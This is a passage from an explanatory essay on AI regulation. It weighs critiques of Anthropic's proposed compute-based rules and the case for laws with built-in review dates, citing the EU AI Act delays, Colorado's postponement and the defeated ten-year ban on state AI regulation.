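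Some critics suspect regulatory capture, where established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, used that phrase about the November plan. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the start-up Argil, argues that only companies with large legal teams could cope with such rules. He also thinks Amodei writes many pages about controlling AI but none about controlling the officials who could shut it down.

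Anthropic's June proposal partly addresses the point about lawyers. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that it would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A small start-up would be exempt, but a growing one would become subject to the rules just as it became a serious competitor. Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to address, because any agency able to stop a dangerous model could also stop a safe one for political reasons.

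Others think the plan is too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Congressman Greg Casar calls instead for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei assumes careful work can make the risks acceptable without really arguing for it. If that assumption is wrong, 90 more days of testing won't help much. METR's October review partly supports this objection, since more time with inadequate methods may produce only more inconclusive results.

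Anthropic's motives are mixed. It called for a slowdown while preparing to sell shares, and METR found that Anthropic's own progress had roughly doubled in speed. Those motives don't make the proposal wrong, but they are a reason to want binding rules and outside checks.

### Laws with review dates

Governments can write laws on the assumption that they will become outdated. Anthropic's June proposal would have officials review at least once a year which developers the rules cover, and eventually replace the computing threshold with one based on abilities. The need for a new threshold is already clear, since OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5. Yearly reviews may still be too infrequent. If METR's time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow about tenfold in a year. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative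 abilities appear in the late 2020s.

Governments have struggled to keep to fixed timetables even over short periods. The EU's AI Act set August 2026 as the start date for many of its rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months, largely because the technical standards that companies needed were late. Colorado's legislature postponed the start of the state's AI law from February to June 2026. In both places lawmakers had misjudged how long preparation would take, which has little to do with forecasting AI.

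A long fixed period carries a different risk. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* quotes Amodei's objection that AI might change the world within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. If it had become law, it would have bound states until 2035 to a judgment made before any of the events of 2026.

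Flexible laws also have weaknesses. Companies can lobby for a weaker threshold at each review, and a busy legislature may skip the review. One remedy is to fix the goal and the review date in the law, let an agency adjust the technical thresholds, and specify what happens if the agency does nothing. The law could keep an existing waiting period in force until the agency publishes its reasons for changing it. Computing thresholds become less accurate as training methods improve, so the law could require the agency to replace the number by a set date or explain publicly why the old one still works.
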